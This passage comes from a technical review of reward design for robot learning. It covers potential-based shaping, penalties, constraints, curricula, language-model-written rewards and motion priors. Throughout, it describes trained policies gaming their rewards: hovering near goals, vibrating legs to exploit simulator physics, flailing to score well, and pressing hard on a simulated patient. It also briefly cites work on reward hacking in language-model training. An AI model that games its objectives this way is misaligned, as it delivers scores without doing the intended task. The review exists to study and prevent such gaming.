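because γΦ₁ and γ²Φ₂ each appear once with a plus and once with a minus. After T moves, only γᵀΦ_T − Φ₀ remains. If the attempt ends in a state whose potential is zero, or continues for so long that γᵀ is negligible, this is simply −Φ₀. It depends on where the robot started and not on what it did afterwards, so the bonuses add the same amount to every policy's return and cannot change which policy is best.

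Klassen reruns the bicycle example without discounting (γ = 1), using potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions and 9 for the goal.

| Reward | Forward move | Backward move | Round trip | Straight to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | −1 | −1 | −2 | 97 |
| 3 points for each forward move | +2 | −1 | +1 | 106 |
| Potential-based | +2 | −4 | −2 | 106 |

The bicycle still gets an immediate reward for going the right way, but the bonus does not change the total reward for a round trip. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects a common overstatement by pointing out that individual moves around a loop can still earn some reward, even though the policy cannot raise its total return by looping.

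The γ in front of Φ(s′) is easy to leave out. A designer who does so rewards plain progress, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which looks just as fair because retreat still costs what approach earned. With discounting, however, these bonuses no longer cancel. They add up to

−Φ₀ + (1 − γ)(Φ₁ + γΦ₂ + γ²Φ₃ + …).

The second part is a small reward at every step for being close to the goal. Tan and colleagues argue that it encourages a robot to stay in a safe state near the goal. A robot that is certain to succeed still gains by finishing, because its progress rises from, say, 0.95 to 1. But the gain is only 0.05, and the robot could lose up to 0.95 if it drops the object. If this were its only reward and it had no second chance, it should try to finish only when its chance of success is above 95%.

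Tan and colleagues compared results with and without the potential-based reward on three tasks with real robot arms. The average success rate was 85.0% with it. Without it, the policies stopped at "good-enough" states and the rate was 41.3%. If the weaker version also lacked the separate reward for completing the task, that would explain some of the drop. Even so, this is a rare measurement on real hardware of policies hovering at such states.

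### What the guarantee leaves out

Potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best under the designer's original reward, even if that reward contains mistakes. Suppose Bora had left the waist out of the main reward and added a potential-based bonus for keeping it straight. The bonus would have cancelled out, and a policy that twisted the waist to its limit would still have been optimal. Tan and colleagues' robots faced a similar risk because their reward for completing a task depended on the learned model's estimate that the task was at least 95% done. In a separate test, that model was wrong about 13 of 180 recorded attempts, and the shaping formula can't correct such errors.

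For the same reason, potential-based shaping does not determine style. If a smooth walk and a limp earn the same total under the main reward, they still earn equal totals after shaping. A designer who prefers the smooth walk has to build that preference into the main reward.

The theorem also does not guarantee that training will find the best policy. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested two potentials on the grid with lava, one based on straight-line distance to the goal and the other on the length of the shortest safe path. With the wider of two fields of view, agents trained on the sparse reward ended with an average success rate of 76%, compared with 93% for shaping by path length and 61% for shaping by straight-line distance. Over training as a whole, the results for straight-line distance were not reliably different from those for the sparse reward. Straight-line distance can lead an agent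 up to the lava where there is no gap.

The same experiments showed that shaping can reward an agent for dying. The guarantee requires the potential to be zero in every state that ends an attempt, including death in the lava. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's potentials were negative everywhere else, so dying raised the potential to zero and earned a bonus. With the straight-line potential, a step into the lava from halfway to the goal earned about 0.5, while the best step toward the goal earned about 0.12.

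Early in training, agents whose reward was shaped by straight-line distance died in 53% of episodes, against 23% with the sparse reward. Dying was never the best policy, because the bonuses cancelled over the whole episode and a dead agent missed the prize. Robot training commonly ends an episode when the robot falls, so a negative potential would reward the moment of falling in the same way.

Some shaped runs failed for reasons nobody has identified. With the narrower field of view and a wall instead of lava, three of the ten runs shaped by path length got stuck in loops and never learned, while all ten sparse runs learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected a small bonus that their negative potential gave at every step, even to an agent standing still. They shifted the potential to turn that bonus into a penalty, but two of ten runs still failed.

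Robot arms pose another difficulty because they are often close to failure even when they are close to success. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) gives the example of dropping an object at the final step, and warns that potential-based shaping can make training unstable in such tasks. It proposes recording which milestones the robot has reached and including them in the potential.

### Tests on a running humanoid

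Jeon and colleagues compared ordinary and potential-based shaping on a much more complicated body, a simulated humanoid that ran at up to about 3.5 metres per second. Its arms were fixed, and a policy controlled its ten leg joints. The baseline reward favoured following speed commands and penalised things like torque and jerky commands. They added three terms that rewarded an upright torso, a body height of 0.60 metres, and leg joints that were symmetrical and pointed forward. They trained ten policies with the baseline alone, ten with the three terms added directly at every step, and ten with the terms added in potential-based form.

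Potential-based shaping made learning only slightly faster and final scores on the baseline reward only slightly higher. Its results varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.95, compared with 1.9 for ordinary shaping and 2.0 for the baseline.

Potential-based and ordinary shaping differed most when Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each added term from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times that value. The potential-based policies performed much the same throughout. With ordinary shaping, large weights made the policies follow the target speed less closely in order to satisfy the added term. The term for an upright torso hurt performance most, because a running body naturally leans and sways. For an engineer with many weights to tune, potential-based shaping's tolerance of different weights may matter more than faster learning.

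Potential-based shaping had much less influence than ordinary shaping on how the robot ended up running. Policies with ordinary shaping ran at an average body height of 0.596 metres, close to the requested 0.60, while those with potential-based shaping ran at 0.639 metres. The weaker influence is useful if 0.60 metres was a rough guess, but it is a drawback if the designer wanted that specific height.

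Both kinds of shaping fixed the inward-turned legs, although by the theorem, potential-based terms should not change which policies are optimal. The most likely explanation is that turned-in legs weren't optimal for the baseline reward, since they made the robot fall in fast turns. The baseline policies had probably got stuck in a poor solution, which shaping helped training to avoid.

Jeon and colleagues had also given up the exact guarantee. Training was unstable when they used the discount factor in the shaping formula, so they replaced it with 1 there and kept 0.99 for the rest of training. This produces the plain-progress reward that Tan and colleagues warn against, which by the sum above amounts to the bonus for closeness at 1% of its weight. The height term therefore still acted as a direct reward, but with a weight of 0.01 instead of the 2.0 used in ordinary shaping. This would do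 little harm to a runner, which has no finish line to hover in front of, but an arm inserting a plug could hover in front of the socket.

All of these humanoid results come from simulation.

### How experts write rewards

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) had 30 experts design rewards for a small simulated task. The participants, mostly graduate students, came from four American research universities and had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research. Each had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings, and received $40, plus $10 if their trained agent finished in the top ten.

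The agent in this task is on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again. The aim is to avoid being hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible. Participants wrote the reward as four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

The true objective can serve as a sparse reward here, with 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise. Every algorithm available to participants could learn from it, but 97% of participants added shaping, and 53% submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong for at least some positions of the food and water. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards worked, compared with 47% when they were in opposite corners.

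Booth and colleagues traced many of the errors to how participants chose reward values. Most participants (83%) ranked the four conditions from best to worst and scored each accordingly, but the algorithm maximizes the sum of rewards over time. One participant gave 0.3 points for being hungry but not thirsty, because it was better than being both. The best policy for that reward was to stay at the water and drink forever, which is the same mistake as rewarding a robot arm for hovering. Only 30% of participants mentioned how rewards add up over time. One of them warned aloud that an agent would collect points at the water instead of looking for food, but still submitted a reward with that flaw.

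Designing a reward by trial and error can also fit it too closely to one algorithm. Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them had already tried another reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents learned from them. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking, with a correlation of 0.07. A reward that works in one laboratory's training setup may therefore do badly in another's.

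The study covers one grid world and one hour of work per person. An engineer with weeks to work on the reward would catch some of these mistakes by watching the robot. But a reward for a real humanoid may have 20 terms instead of four numbers, and nobody can check it by calculating its best policy.

### Sparse rewards can be gamed too

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of training methods for language models, argues that sparse rewards are harder to hack because they offer "fewer degrees of freedom". This is right for loops and hovering, because both require a reward that the robot can keep collecting without finishing the task, and a robot rewarded only for success gets nothing until it succeeds.

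But a sparse reward doesn't specify how the robot should succeed. The arm that moved the table instead of the block was training on a sparse reward, and the block did end up in the right place. Joints left out of the reward are also a bigger problem, because a sparse reward includes none of them. If Bora had rewarded the humanoid only for reaching the end of a course, a waist twisted to 45 degrees would have earned as much as a straight one. Park and colleagues observe that designers add dense terms partly to stop policies from exploiting a vague objective. ANYmal's dense penalties on collisions and abrupt movements, for example, rule out some bad ways of following a speed command.

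Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, used automated detectors to look for hacking in 15,247 training episodes across video games, simulated robots and other tasks. They found that the density of the reward and its agreement with the true objective both significantly affected how often hacking occurred.

Sparse rewards are somewhat harder to exploit early in training, because a robot moving at random rarely triggers the reward, even by cheating. They become easier to exploit when training starts from a policy that already succeeds some of the time, as engineers often do with robot arms by using a pretrained policy. That policy earns the reward regularly, so training can then favour any quicker or easier way of triggering it.

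## Repairing the reward with penalties, constraints, curricula and language models

When a robot learns to move badly, its designers can change the objective and still train from scratch. They can penalise the bad motion, forbid it, introduce parts of the reward one at a time, or have a language model write the reward. None of these repairs needs a library of learned skills. Three of the projects below produced policies that walked on real four-legged robots.

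### What the penalties are for

*Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical reward for a walking robot. It has one term for following commands, five for protecting the hardware and six for the style of the motion. Seven of the twelve terms are listed below, each with the kind of failure it discourages.

| Term | What it rewards or penalises | Failure it discourages |
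|---|---|---|
| Velocity tracking | Rewards matching the commanded speed and turning rate | Standing still, wandering off |
| Joint torque | Penalises large torques | Overworked motors, wasted energy |
| Action rate | Penalises sudden changes in the joints' target angles | Vibrating motors |
| Foot air time | Rewards longer steps | Shuffling, dragging a leg |
| Posture | Penalises joint angles far from a preferred pose | Twisted waist, legs turned inward |
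| Foot slip | Penalises feet that slide while touching the ground | Skating |
| Body contact | Penalises contact by anything except the feet | Crawling on knees or belly |

Each reward term adds a weight to tune, and the terms interact. For example, a heavier torque penalty may lead to lower steps, so the designer may have to raise the reward for air time. Kim and colleagues list earlier walking controllers with 6 to 14 reward terms and report that tuning the weights often takes several months.

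### Standing still to save energy

A penalty can also stop a robot from learning its task. Suppose an arm earns 1 point per step while it does its task and loses 0.4 points per step for the effort of moving. Doing the task then earns 0.6 per step, and keeping still earns 0. An untrained arm moves around without achieving anything, so it earns −0.4. It can improve most quickly by moving less, but an arm that hardly moves is unlikely to discover how to do the task.

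Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2024), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, proposed a two-stage *reward curriculum* that first trains the policy on the reward terms that describe the task and adds the penalties later. In one simulated test, a robot finger had to keep an object spinning. Policies trained on the full reward from the start learned only to keep their movements small, while policies trained with the curriculum did the task. The curriculum generally helped more when the penalty had a larger weight. It helped little on easy tasks and on tasks the robot could not learn even without a penalty.

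Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, tested a refined version on more robots. Its reward is

(1 − w) × task reward + w × behaviour reward,

where the behaviour reward consists mostly of penalties for effort and jerky motion. The weight w stays at 0 until the task reward has levelled off at more than 1.5 times what a random policy earns. It then rises to its target over 200,000 steps. The two learning algorithms in the study, SAC and TD3, are *off-policy*, which means that they store past steps and keep learning from them. Each stored step has its two rewards recorded separately, so the algorithm can rescore old experience whenever w changes.

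| Simulated benchmark | Measure | Full reward from the start | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control Suite, 12 tasks | Average task reward | 0.419 | 0.594 |
| ManiSkill3, 4 robot-arm tasks | Success rate | 62.1% | 97.6% |
| Mobile robot among obstacles | Success rate | 52.4% | 65.8% |

These are averages over both algorithms with three random seeds each, and none of the policies ran on hardware.

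Freitag and colleagues classify standing still to save energy as reward hacking. In the finger task, however, the reward was sound. With SAC, the policies that spun the object averaged 0.83 on the full reward, penalties included, while those trained on the full reward from the start averaged 0.44. Training on the full reward from the start had got stuck in a local optimum, so changing the order of training was enough to fix the problem.

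A curriculum doesn't help if giving up the task scores best. The ManiSkill3 results in the table are for a target weight of 0.25. At 0.75, success fell to almost 0% with or without the curriculum, even though the curriculum policies had already learned the tasks in the first stage. At that weight, giving up the task probably scored better than doing it. The mobile robot had a similar problem in a version where the reward for reaching the goal also shrank in the second stage. With SAC, ignoring the goal and collecting the behaviour reward then scored better than reaching the goal.

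Freitag and colleagues also left out a collision penalty, because in their tests it mainly discouraged exploration and did not improve the final policies. They scaled the mobile robot's behaviour terms to run from −1 to 1, to discourage the robot from crashing early to escape penalties.

### A curriculum gate that accepted everything

A curriculum needs a rule for when to move on, and that rule can be wrong in the same way as a reward. Bora found an example while training the simulated humanoid to lift one leg. The curriculum increased the size of the designed motion in steps. The policy could advance only when its error in following the motion, averaged over all the tracked joints and the whole movement, was below 0.25 radians (about 14 degrees).

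The policy passed every check with an average error of 0.06 to 0.07 radians, but the hip of the leg it was supposed to lift missed its target by 1.03 radians (59 degrees). The robot was keeping both feet on the floor, so a rule against falling made no difference.

The average hid the miss because one joint was wrong for part of the time, while the others were nearly right throughout. Suppose one of n joints misses by e* for a fraction ρ of the motion, and every other error is at most ε. The average error is then at most

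ρe*/n + ε.

A gate with threshold τ therefore accepts any miss smaller than

n(τ − ε)/ρ.

Bora's example has ten joints, a threshold of 0.25 radians and a 59-degree (1.03-radian) hip miss lasting 30% of the motion. The miss adds only 0.3 × 1.03/10 = 0.031 radians to the average error, an eighth of the threshold. Even if all the other errors were 0.05 radians, the gate would accept a hip miss of up to 6.7 radians. That is more than a full turn of the joint, so the gate could not have rejected any physically possible hip failure.

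There was a sign of this in the training logs. The curriculum could advance at most once every 42 updates or so, and it advanced seven times at intervals of 41 to 44 updates. A gate that never blocks an advance doesn't show whether the robot has the skill, so Bora recommends logging blocked advances and distrusting any curriculum that has none.

Bora's proposed gate uses the largest error among the joints that are meant to move. It also requires the lifted foot to reach a minimum height and to carry less than 1 newton for part of the movement. The gate includes the force condition because measuring height alone had already failed. During training, the measured foot height was 61–69% of its target, but the policy did not lift the foot at all when it ran without the random variation added to its actions in training. That variation had been tipping the foot onto its toe, which raised the foot's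 centre of mass while the foot still carried about 360 newtons.

A gate can also be impossible to pass. Bora once required the foot to be in the air for 50% of the swing, but the designed motion, played back at half size, kept it there for only about 30%. Two of the switching rules that Freitag and colleagues tried in 2026 had fixed thresholds, and neither ever triggered in a task with a swimming fish. Bora suggests playing the designed motion through the gate before training, which would catch a threshold that is too strict. An engineer could also play back a deliberate failure, such as standing still, to catch one that is too loose.

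### Limits instead of weights

Some penalties stand in for limits. A designer may not care how much torque a motor uses as long as it stays within its rating, but a penalty charges for all of it. Kim and colleagues turned most of the usual terms into *constraints*. Training looks for the policy with the highest return J(π) among those that satisfy

C_k(π) ≤ d_k for every constraint k,

where C_k is the expected total of some cost, such as time spent outside a joint's range, and d_k is its limit. Their controller kept three reward terms, for velocity tracking, torque and smoothness, and had 11 constraints. Six limit how often something undesirable happens, and five limit an average, such as the speed at which the feet slip.

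To train with these limits, Kim and colleagues add a *logarithmic barrier* to the return and maximise

J(π) + (1/t) Σ log(d_k − C_k(π)),

where t sets how steep the barrier is. With t = 100, a policy that is 1 unit inside a limit gains only about 0.01 points for each unit it moves further away from it. At 0.01 units inside, the rate is 1 point per unit, a hundred times higher. The barrier therefore has little effect until the policy gets close to the limit. An untrained policy breaks many limits, and the logarithm of a negative number is undefined, so the method starts with looser limits and tightens them as the policy improves.

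The team trained controllers for six four-legged robots and the humanoid Atlas, all simulated and weighing between 11 and 135 kg. Of the three reward weights, only the one for torque had to change between robots. Some limits changed too, but they have physical units, so an engineer can set them from a data sheet or the robot's leg length.

Two of the robots, Raibo and Mini-cheetah, also walked in the real world, over stairs, slippery hills and loose planks. Raibo climbed a slope of about 32 degrees at 1 metre per second. The team recorded about 25 minutes of its outdoor walking to check whether it stayed within the limits its sensors could measure.

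| Constraint | Limit | Simulated Raibo | Real Raibo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angle out of range | 2.5% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| Joint speed out of range | 2.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Joint torque out of range | 2.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Foot contact off schedule | 25% | 16% | – |
| Foot clearance in a step | At least 7 cm | 11 cm | – |

The percentages are averages over time and over the joints or legs. They are direct evidence that the limits can hold on a real machine, which few studies of rewards provide. The limits also held in simulation when the team doubled the weight on torque or smoothness, so an engineer could adjust those weights without breaking the limits.

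Constraints still depend on the designer knowing what to forbid. To stop Atlas from spreading its legs too far, the team set limits for its hips after watching online videos of the robot. The foot-contact schedule is a hand-written description of a trot, so the designers supplied much of the natural-looking gait. When they replaced it with a schedule for bounding, Mini-cheetah learned to bound.

A policy may also settle right on a limit. For comparison, Kim and colleagues trained Raibo with an older method, P3O, which penalises a policy only when it breaks a constraint. The resulting policy finished exactly on the limits for joint angle, foot slip, unwanted body motion and left-right symmetry. The barrier keeps policies a little further inside, but it does not favour any motion over another when both are well inside the limits. If a waist is allowed to turn 45 degrees, that constraint would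 do little to discourage a policy from holding it at 40.

### Adding a controller's experience

If several motions earn nearly the same reward, a designer can influence which one the policy learns without changing the reward. *MPC-Injection* (Xing, Ree and Plancher, 2026) does this with data from *model predictive control* (MPC). An MPC controller uses a model of the robot's physics to plan a short way ahead, carries out the first action, and then plans again. The resulting gaits are usually orderly because the controller's cost function describes an orderly gait.

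The researchers recorded the controller running in the simulator and mixed the recordings into the stored experience of an off-policy algorithm, where they made up 25% of the data. The algorithm scores the recorded steps with its own task reward and gets no reward for copying the controller's actions. But the recordings contain many states that an untrained robot would seldom reach, such as being upright in the middle of a stride, and the algorithm learns which actions work well in those states.

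The first test was a simulated two-legged walker whose reward depended only on how fast its torso moved forward. Without the controller's data, it learned to move with its torso dragging on the ground. With 25% controller data, it walked upright in all five training runs with SAC and all five with TD3. Returns were similar with and without the controller's data, so the training curves could not be used to tell which policy walked.

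A simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, learned to vibrate its legs when trained on a two-term reward. With 25% controller data, it learned to trot in all five runs. When the team replaced the trotting recordings with bounding ones, the robot learned to bound. But with 50% or more controller data, the two-legged walker's gait was irregular. Xing and colleagues attribute this to states that dominated training but that the policy could not reliably reach by itself.

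They also compared the Go2 policy with one trained on a reward with 21 tuned terms and one trained with an *adversarial motion prior*, which rewards motion that a second network cannot distinguish from recordings, here the same MPC data. In simulation, the policy trained with mixed-in data used less torque on average than either. At a commanded speed of 0.5 metres per second, its typical speed error was 0.067 metres per second, against 0.071 for the motion prior and 0.091 for the 21-term reward. Ten trials per condition showed no clear difference between its recovery from sideways pushes and the motion prior's.

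All three policies then ran on a real Go2. The one trained with mixed-in data trotted steadily, the one with 21 terms was stable but put its feet down hard, and the one with the motion prior moved with a shuffling gait. Xing and colleagues describe these trials without measurements, so the results show that the trot can transfer to hardware but not how reliably.

The method needs neither animal recordings nor previously learned skills, which makes it a useful comparison for methods that rely on either. But someone still has to describe the gait in the controller's cost function. Xing and colleagues did this in less than half a day per experiment, starting from existing software. The method also leaves the scooting policy's return unchanged, so the reward does not stop later training from drifting back to scooting. The researchers expect the controller's data to have less influence in long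 training runs, and their early experiments are consistent with that.

### Rewards written by language models

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, automated the cycle of writing a reward, watching the result and trying again. Their system used GPT-4 and worked as follows:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, with any existing reward removed.
2. It writes 16 different reward functions as Python code.
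3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains policies with each reward that runs without errors.
4. A *fitness function* scores the policies on the task itself, for example by distance covered or success rate.
5. The system keeps the best reward and reports back to GPT-4 how each of its terms changed during training.
6. GPT-4 writes 16 revised versions, which might change a weight, rewrite a term or add a new one.

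The loop runs for five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran it five times per task, so each task could involve 400 candidate rewards. Across 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, the resulting rewards outperformed those written by human experts in 83% of tasks. Without feedback on individual reward terms, the average score fell by 28.6% on the nine tasks where the team tested this.

The fitness function in step 4 is also a proxy. If it measures only speed, the search will favour whichever reward produces the fastest robot, however it moves. Ma and colleagues saw this with a simulated humanoid that had to run. They replaced the automatic feedback with a person's descriptions of what was wrong with each gait. The resulting robot was slower, at 5.58 against 7.53 on the speed measure, but 15 of 20 people preferred its running.

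Most of the same team then adapted the system for real robots (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024). *DrEureka* points out that a policy can often raise its simulated score by overexerting the motors or moving unnaturally, so the search tends to favour rewards without safety terms. Adding a safety penalty at the end could make the robot too cautious, because the penalty has not been balanced against the other terms. DrEureka instead prompts the language model from the start to include terms for stability, smoothness and other desirable qualities of motion.

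The second addition automates domain randomization. The system tests the first trained policy while varying one simulator property at a time, such as friction, to find the range in which the policy still succeeds. The language model then chooses which properties to randomize and how widely, within those ranges. It proposes several configurations, and the system trains a policy with each one. These policies trained under different conditions and can't be compared fairly in simulation, so the researchers tested all of them in the real world.

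With DrEureka's policies, a real Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, walked 34% faster and 20% farther over various terrains than with policies from an existing human-designed setup. Another policy kept the robot balanced on a yoga ball for minutes at a time. These results show that a language model can write rewards for feasible motion, but speed and distance are poor measures of how natural the motion is.

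### Testing language-model rewards for naturalness

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compared six of these systems under the same conditions and had people watch the results. Its benchmark, BIRD, covers 21 simulated tasks from four collections: robot arms handling objects (Meta-World), simple moving bodies (Gym MuJoCo), robot arms assisting a patient (Assistax) and a humanoid that walks or crawls (HumanoidBench).

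The six systems were Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent, R*, CARD and RDA. Claude Opus 5 wrote the rewards for all of them. Each search trained 40 policies, except CARD's, which trained four. The first five systems received their policies' benchmark scores, while RDA used a vision-language model to judge images of the robot. REvolve did best overall, though RDA beat it on HumanoidBench, and no other system was consistently better than the rest.

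The researchers also tested 30 design choices, such as how much history the language model sees, and only four clearly helped. They combined a few simple choices to build two new systems, which ranked first and second overall.

Two of the researchers then watched 257 clips of trained policies without knowing which system had produced each one. They rated every clip on a five-point scale for completion, meaning whether the robot did the task, and most clips for naturalness, meaning whether it did the task the way they expected. None of the systems, including the two new ones, consistently achieved both completion and naturalness on Assistax or HumanoidBench.

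Each benchmark comes with a hand-written reward, which BIRD calls the *reference reward* and hides from the language model. For walking in HumanoidBench, this reward multiplies terms for upright posture, forward speed and low effort. Of 67 humanoid policies, 9 earned more than 75% of the reference reward. The raters judged all 9 unnatural, with no score above 2 out of 5. The researchers' examples show robots flailing frantically.

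To check whether the flailing came from the learning algorithm, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both earned about as much of the reference reward as the 9 trained policies. This is strong evidence of a flaw in the reward, because no training was involved and rocking in place is clearly not walking. It doesn't show that rocking earns more than a natural walk would. Measuring the distance travelled should catch the rocking but could miss the backward hop.

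In Assistax's scratching task, a robot arm has to scratch a simulated patient's itch. One policy earned at least 75% of the reference reward, although at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg, which would be enough to cause severe pain. The policy scored poorly on a second Assistax reward, which represents human preferences, so the benchmark already included a measure that could be used to detect the problem.

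Force is also hard to see in a video, and the raters' judgements of task completion matched the benchmark scores much less closely on Assistax than on simple arm tasks.

| Benchmark | Clips | Correlation between completion ratings and benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.78 |
| Gym MuJoCo | 41 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.26 |

The low correlations have different causes. On Assistax, the raters gave higher marks than the benchmark, often because they couldn't see whether the tool was touching its target. On HumanoidBench, the raters gave lower marks because the reference reward gave credit for upright forward motion that they didn't consider walking or crawling.

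The rating study is small, and both raters co-wrote the paper. On clips they both rated, their scores correlated at 0.83 for completion (24 clips) but only 0.54 for naturalness (17 clips). The humanoid result depends less on fine judgements, because 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible. But this means almost every humanoid policy looked unnatural, including those that scored badly. The 9 high scorers therefore show that a good score doesn't guarantee natural motion, but not whether optimising for the score made the motion worse.

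The researchers suspect that better language models will widen the gap between score and naturalness unless the search also rewards naturalness. DrEureka's request for smooth and stable motion is a step in that direction. BIRD includes an implementation of DrEureka, but DrEureka wasn't among the six systems compared, so it is unclear whether asking for safe motion would have prevented the flailing or the 3-kilonewton scratch.

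## Adding human or animal motion data to the reward

Penalties, limits and planners all require someone to describe good motion. Recordings of people and animals can provide examples of it instead. In the methods below, recorded motion shapes the reward or supplies target poses, but the policy still has to learn how to move the robot. Researchers usually train frozen skills on the same kind of recordings, so these results indicate how much of a skill library's benefit could come from the data alone.

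### Tracking a reference motion

Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMimic*, trained simulated characters, including a human figure and a model of the Atlas robot, to copy recorded cartwheels, flips and kicks. The recording first has to be *retargeted*, which means converting it to the joint angles of the new body. This gives a *reference motion*, a sequence of target poses. The reward at each step is a weighted sum:

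r = w_I × r_imitation + w_G × r_task

The imitation part grows as the pose gets closer to the reference. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RuN*, use a typical version for the Unitree G1 humanoid:

r_imitation = exp(−0.6‖q − q_ref‖²) + 0.2 exp(−0.5‖v − v_ref‖²)

q holds the joint angles in radians, v holds the joint speeds, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared errors. If ten joints are each off by 0.3 radians (17 degrees), the first term falls from 1 to 0.58. If one joint is off by 0.1 radians, it falls only to 0.994, so this reward has the same flat peak as the usual reward for velocity.

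The policy also receives a *phase* between 0 and 1, the fraction of the recording that has passed. Peng and colleagues found two training rules critical for acrobatic motion. One starts each attempt at a random point in the recording, so that a character can practise landing a flip before it has learned to take off. The other ends an attempt early when it goes wrong. The trained characters moved almost exactly like the recordings when nothing disturbed them.

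Tracking works less well when the task requires something the recording doesn't contain, such as a sharper turn, because the reward at each moment is highest for one particular pose. With many recordings, the designer also needs a program that picks the right one to follow.

### Adversarial motion priors

Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, replaced the comparison with a single pose by a *motion prior*, a model that scores how much any short movement resembles the recordings as a whole. The model is a second network, called the discriminator, which receives two successive states, s and s′. It learns to output +1 if they come from a recording and −1 if they come from the policy, by minimising

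E_data[(D(s, s′) − 1)²] + E_policy[(D(s, s′) + 1)²] + (w/2) E_data[‖∇D(s, s′)‖²].

The third term keeps the output from changing sharply near recorded motion, which makes training more stable. The discriminator's output then becomes a *style reward*:

r_style = max(0, 1 − 0.25(D(s, s′) − 1)²)

A movement gets a reward of 1 if the discriminator outputs 1, 0.75 if it outputs 0, and 0 if it outputs −1. The policy trains on a weighted sum of this reward and the task reward. The policy and discriminator train together, so as the policy's motion improves, the discriminator has to find subtler differences between that motion and the recorded data.

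No one has to choose a motion clip or line it up in time. One of the simulated characters learned to cross an obstacle course with a task reward for forward progress alone, combining running, jumping and rolling from its motion recordings as the course required.

### Dog motion on a four-legged robot

Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, applied the method to a real robot, the four-legged A1. Their data was 4.5 seconds of a German Shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning in place. The task reward had one term for matching a commanded velocity and one for matching a commanded turning rate. Its weight was 0.35, and the style reward's was 0.65. Training ran for 4 billion steps, or about 4.2 years of simulated motion, and took 16 hours on one graphics card.

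They compared this policy with one trained on the reward from Rudin and colleagues, which has 13 hand-written style terms, and another trained on the task reward alone. They report energy use as *cost of transport*, the mechanical power of the motors divided by the product of the robot's weight and speed.

| Commanded speed (m/s) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed, dog motion | 0.36 | 0.77 | 1.11 | 1.52 |
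| Average speed, hand-tuned style | 0.41 | 0.88 | 1.28 | 1.67 |
| Average speed, no style term | 0.42 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 1.61 |
| Cost of transport, dog motion | 1.07 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.12 |
| Cost of transport, hand-tuned style | 1.54 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| Cost of transport, no style term | 14.03 | 8.00 | 6.05 | 5.18 |

All of these figures come from simulation. The policy with no style term kept closest to the commanded speeds overall, but did so by vibrating its legs against the ground, exploiting errors in the simulator's physics. This motion was so violent that Escontrela and colleagues never ran the policy on the real robot. The other two policies both missed the commanded speed by an average of 0.06 metres per second. The one trained on dog motion moved slower than commanded, and the hand-tuned one moved faster.

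Training with dog motion data reduced the cost of transport by 21% to 32% compared with the hand-tuned reward. Escontrela and colleagues suggest that the policy learned some of the efficiency that dogs evolved. That is plausible, but they tested only one hand-tuned reward, and a heavier penalty on torque might also have saved energy.

The policy trained on dog motion transferred to the real A1, which followed a route with sharp turns. When the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 metres per second, the robot switched from a pace to a canter, as an animal might. The reward had no explicit term for gait, but the recordings contained both gaits, and the policy learned when to use each.

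### Generating a reference for each command

More recent methods train a generative model on the recordings, freeze it, and use it to produce reference motions while the policy trains. *Natural Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Generative Motion Prior* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained such a model on about 16 minutes of human walking. The model predicts the next pose from the current pose and a velocity command, so the reference always fits the command. The policy earns reward for matching the reference's joint angles and the positions of points such as its wrists and ankles.

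Zhang and colleagues measured naturalness by *Fréchet distance*, which compares the mean and spread of motion features, such as joint angles, with those of the recordings. A lower score means a closer match, but scores from different studies aren't comparable because the features and recordings differ. In simulation, a full-size humanoid trained with the potential-based reward from Jeon and colleagues scored 3.12 on joint angles. The score fell to 2.09 with an adversarial prior and 0.93 with the generative motion prior (GMP). The reward for following velocity commands was 11% lower with the adversarial prior and 5% lower with GMP. When GMP was used without the reward for matching wrists, ankles and similar points, the velocity reward was almost as high as with neither prior, but the Fréchet distance rose to 1.07.

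Li and colleagues also use a frozen generator, trained on 400 sequences of human walking and running, but they put its output directly into the controller:

target angles = q_ref + correction

The policy learns only the correction. The generator produces poses without accounting for balance or contact, so it isn't a motor skill. Li and colleagues compared several simulated G1 policies, including versions of their system, RuN, with parts removed.

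| Policy | Fréchet distance | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid-Gym, no motion data | 3.87 | 0.273 |
| RuN without the generator | 2.66 | 0.276 |
| Adversarial motion prior | 2.82 | 0.290 |
| GMP | 1.19 | 0.317 |
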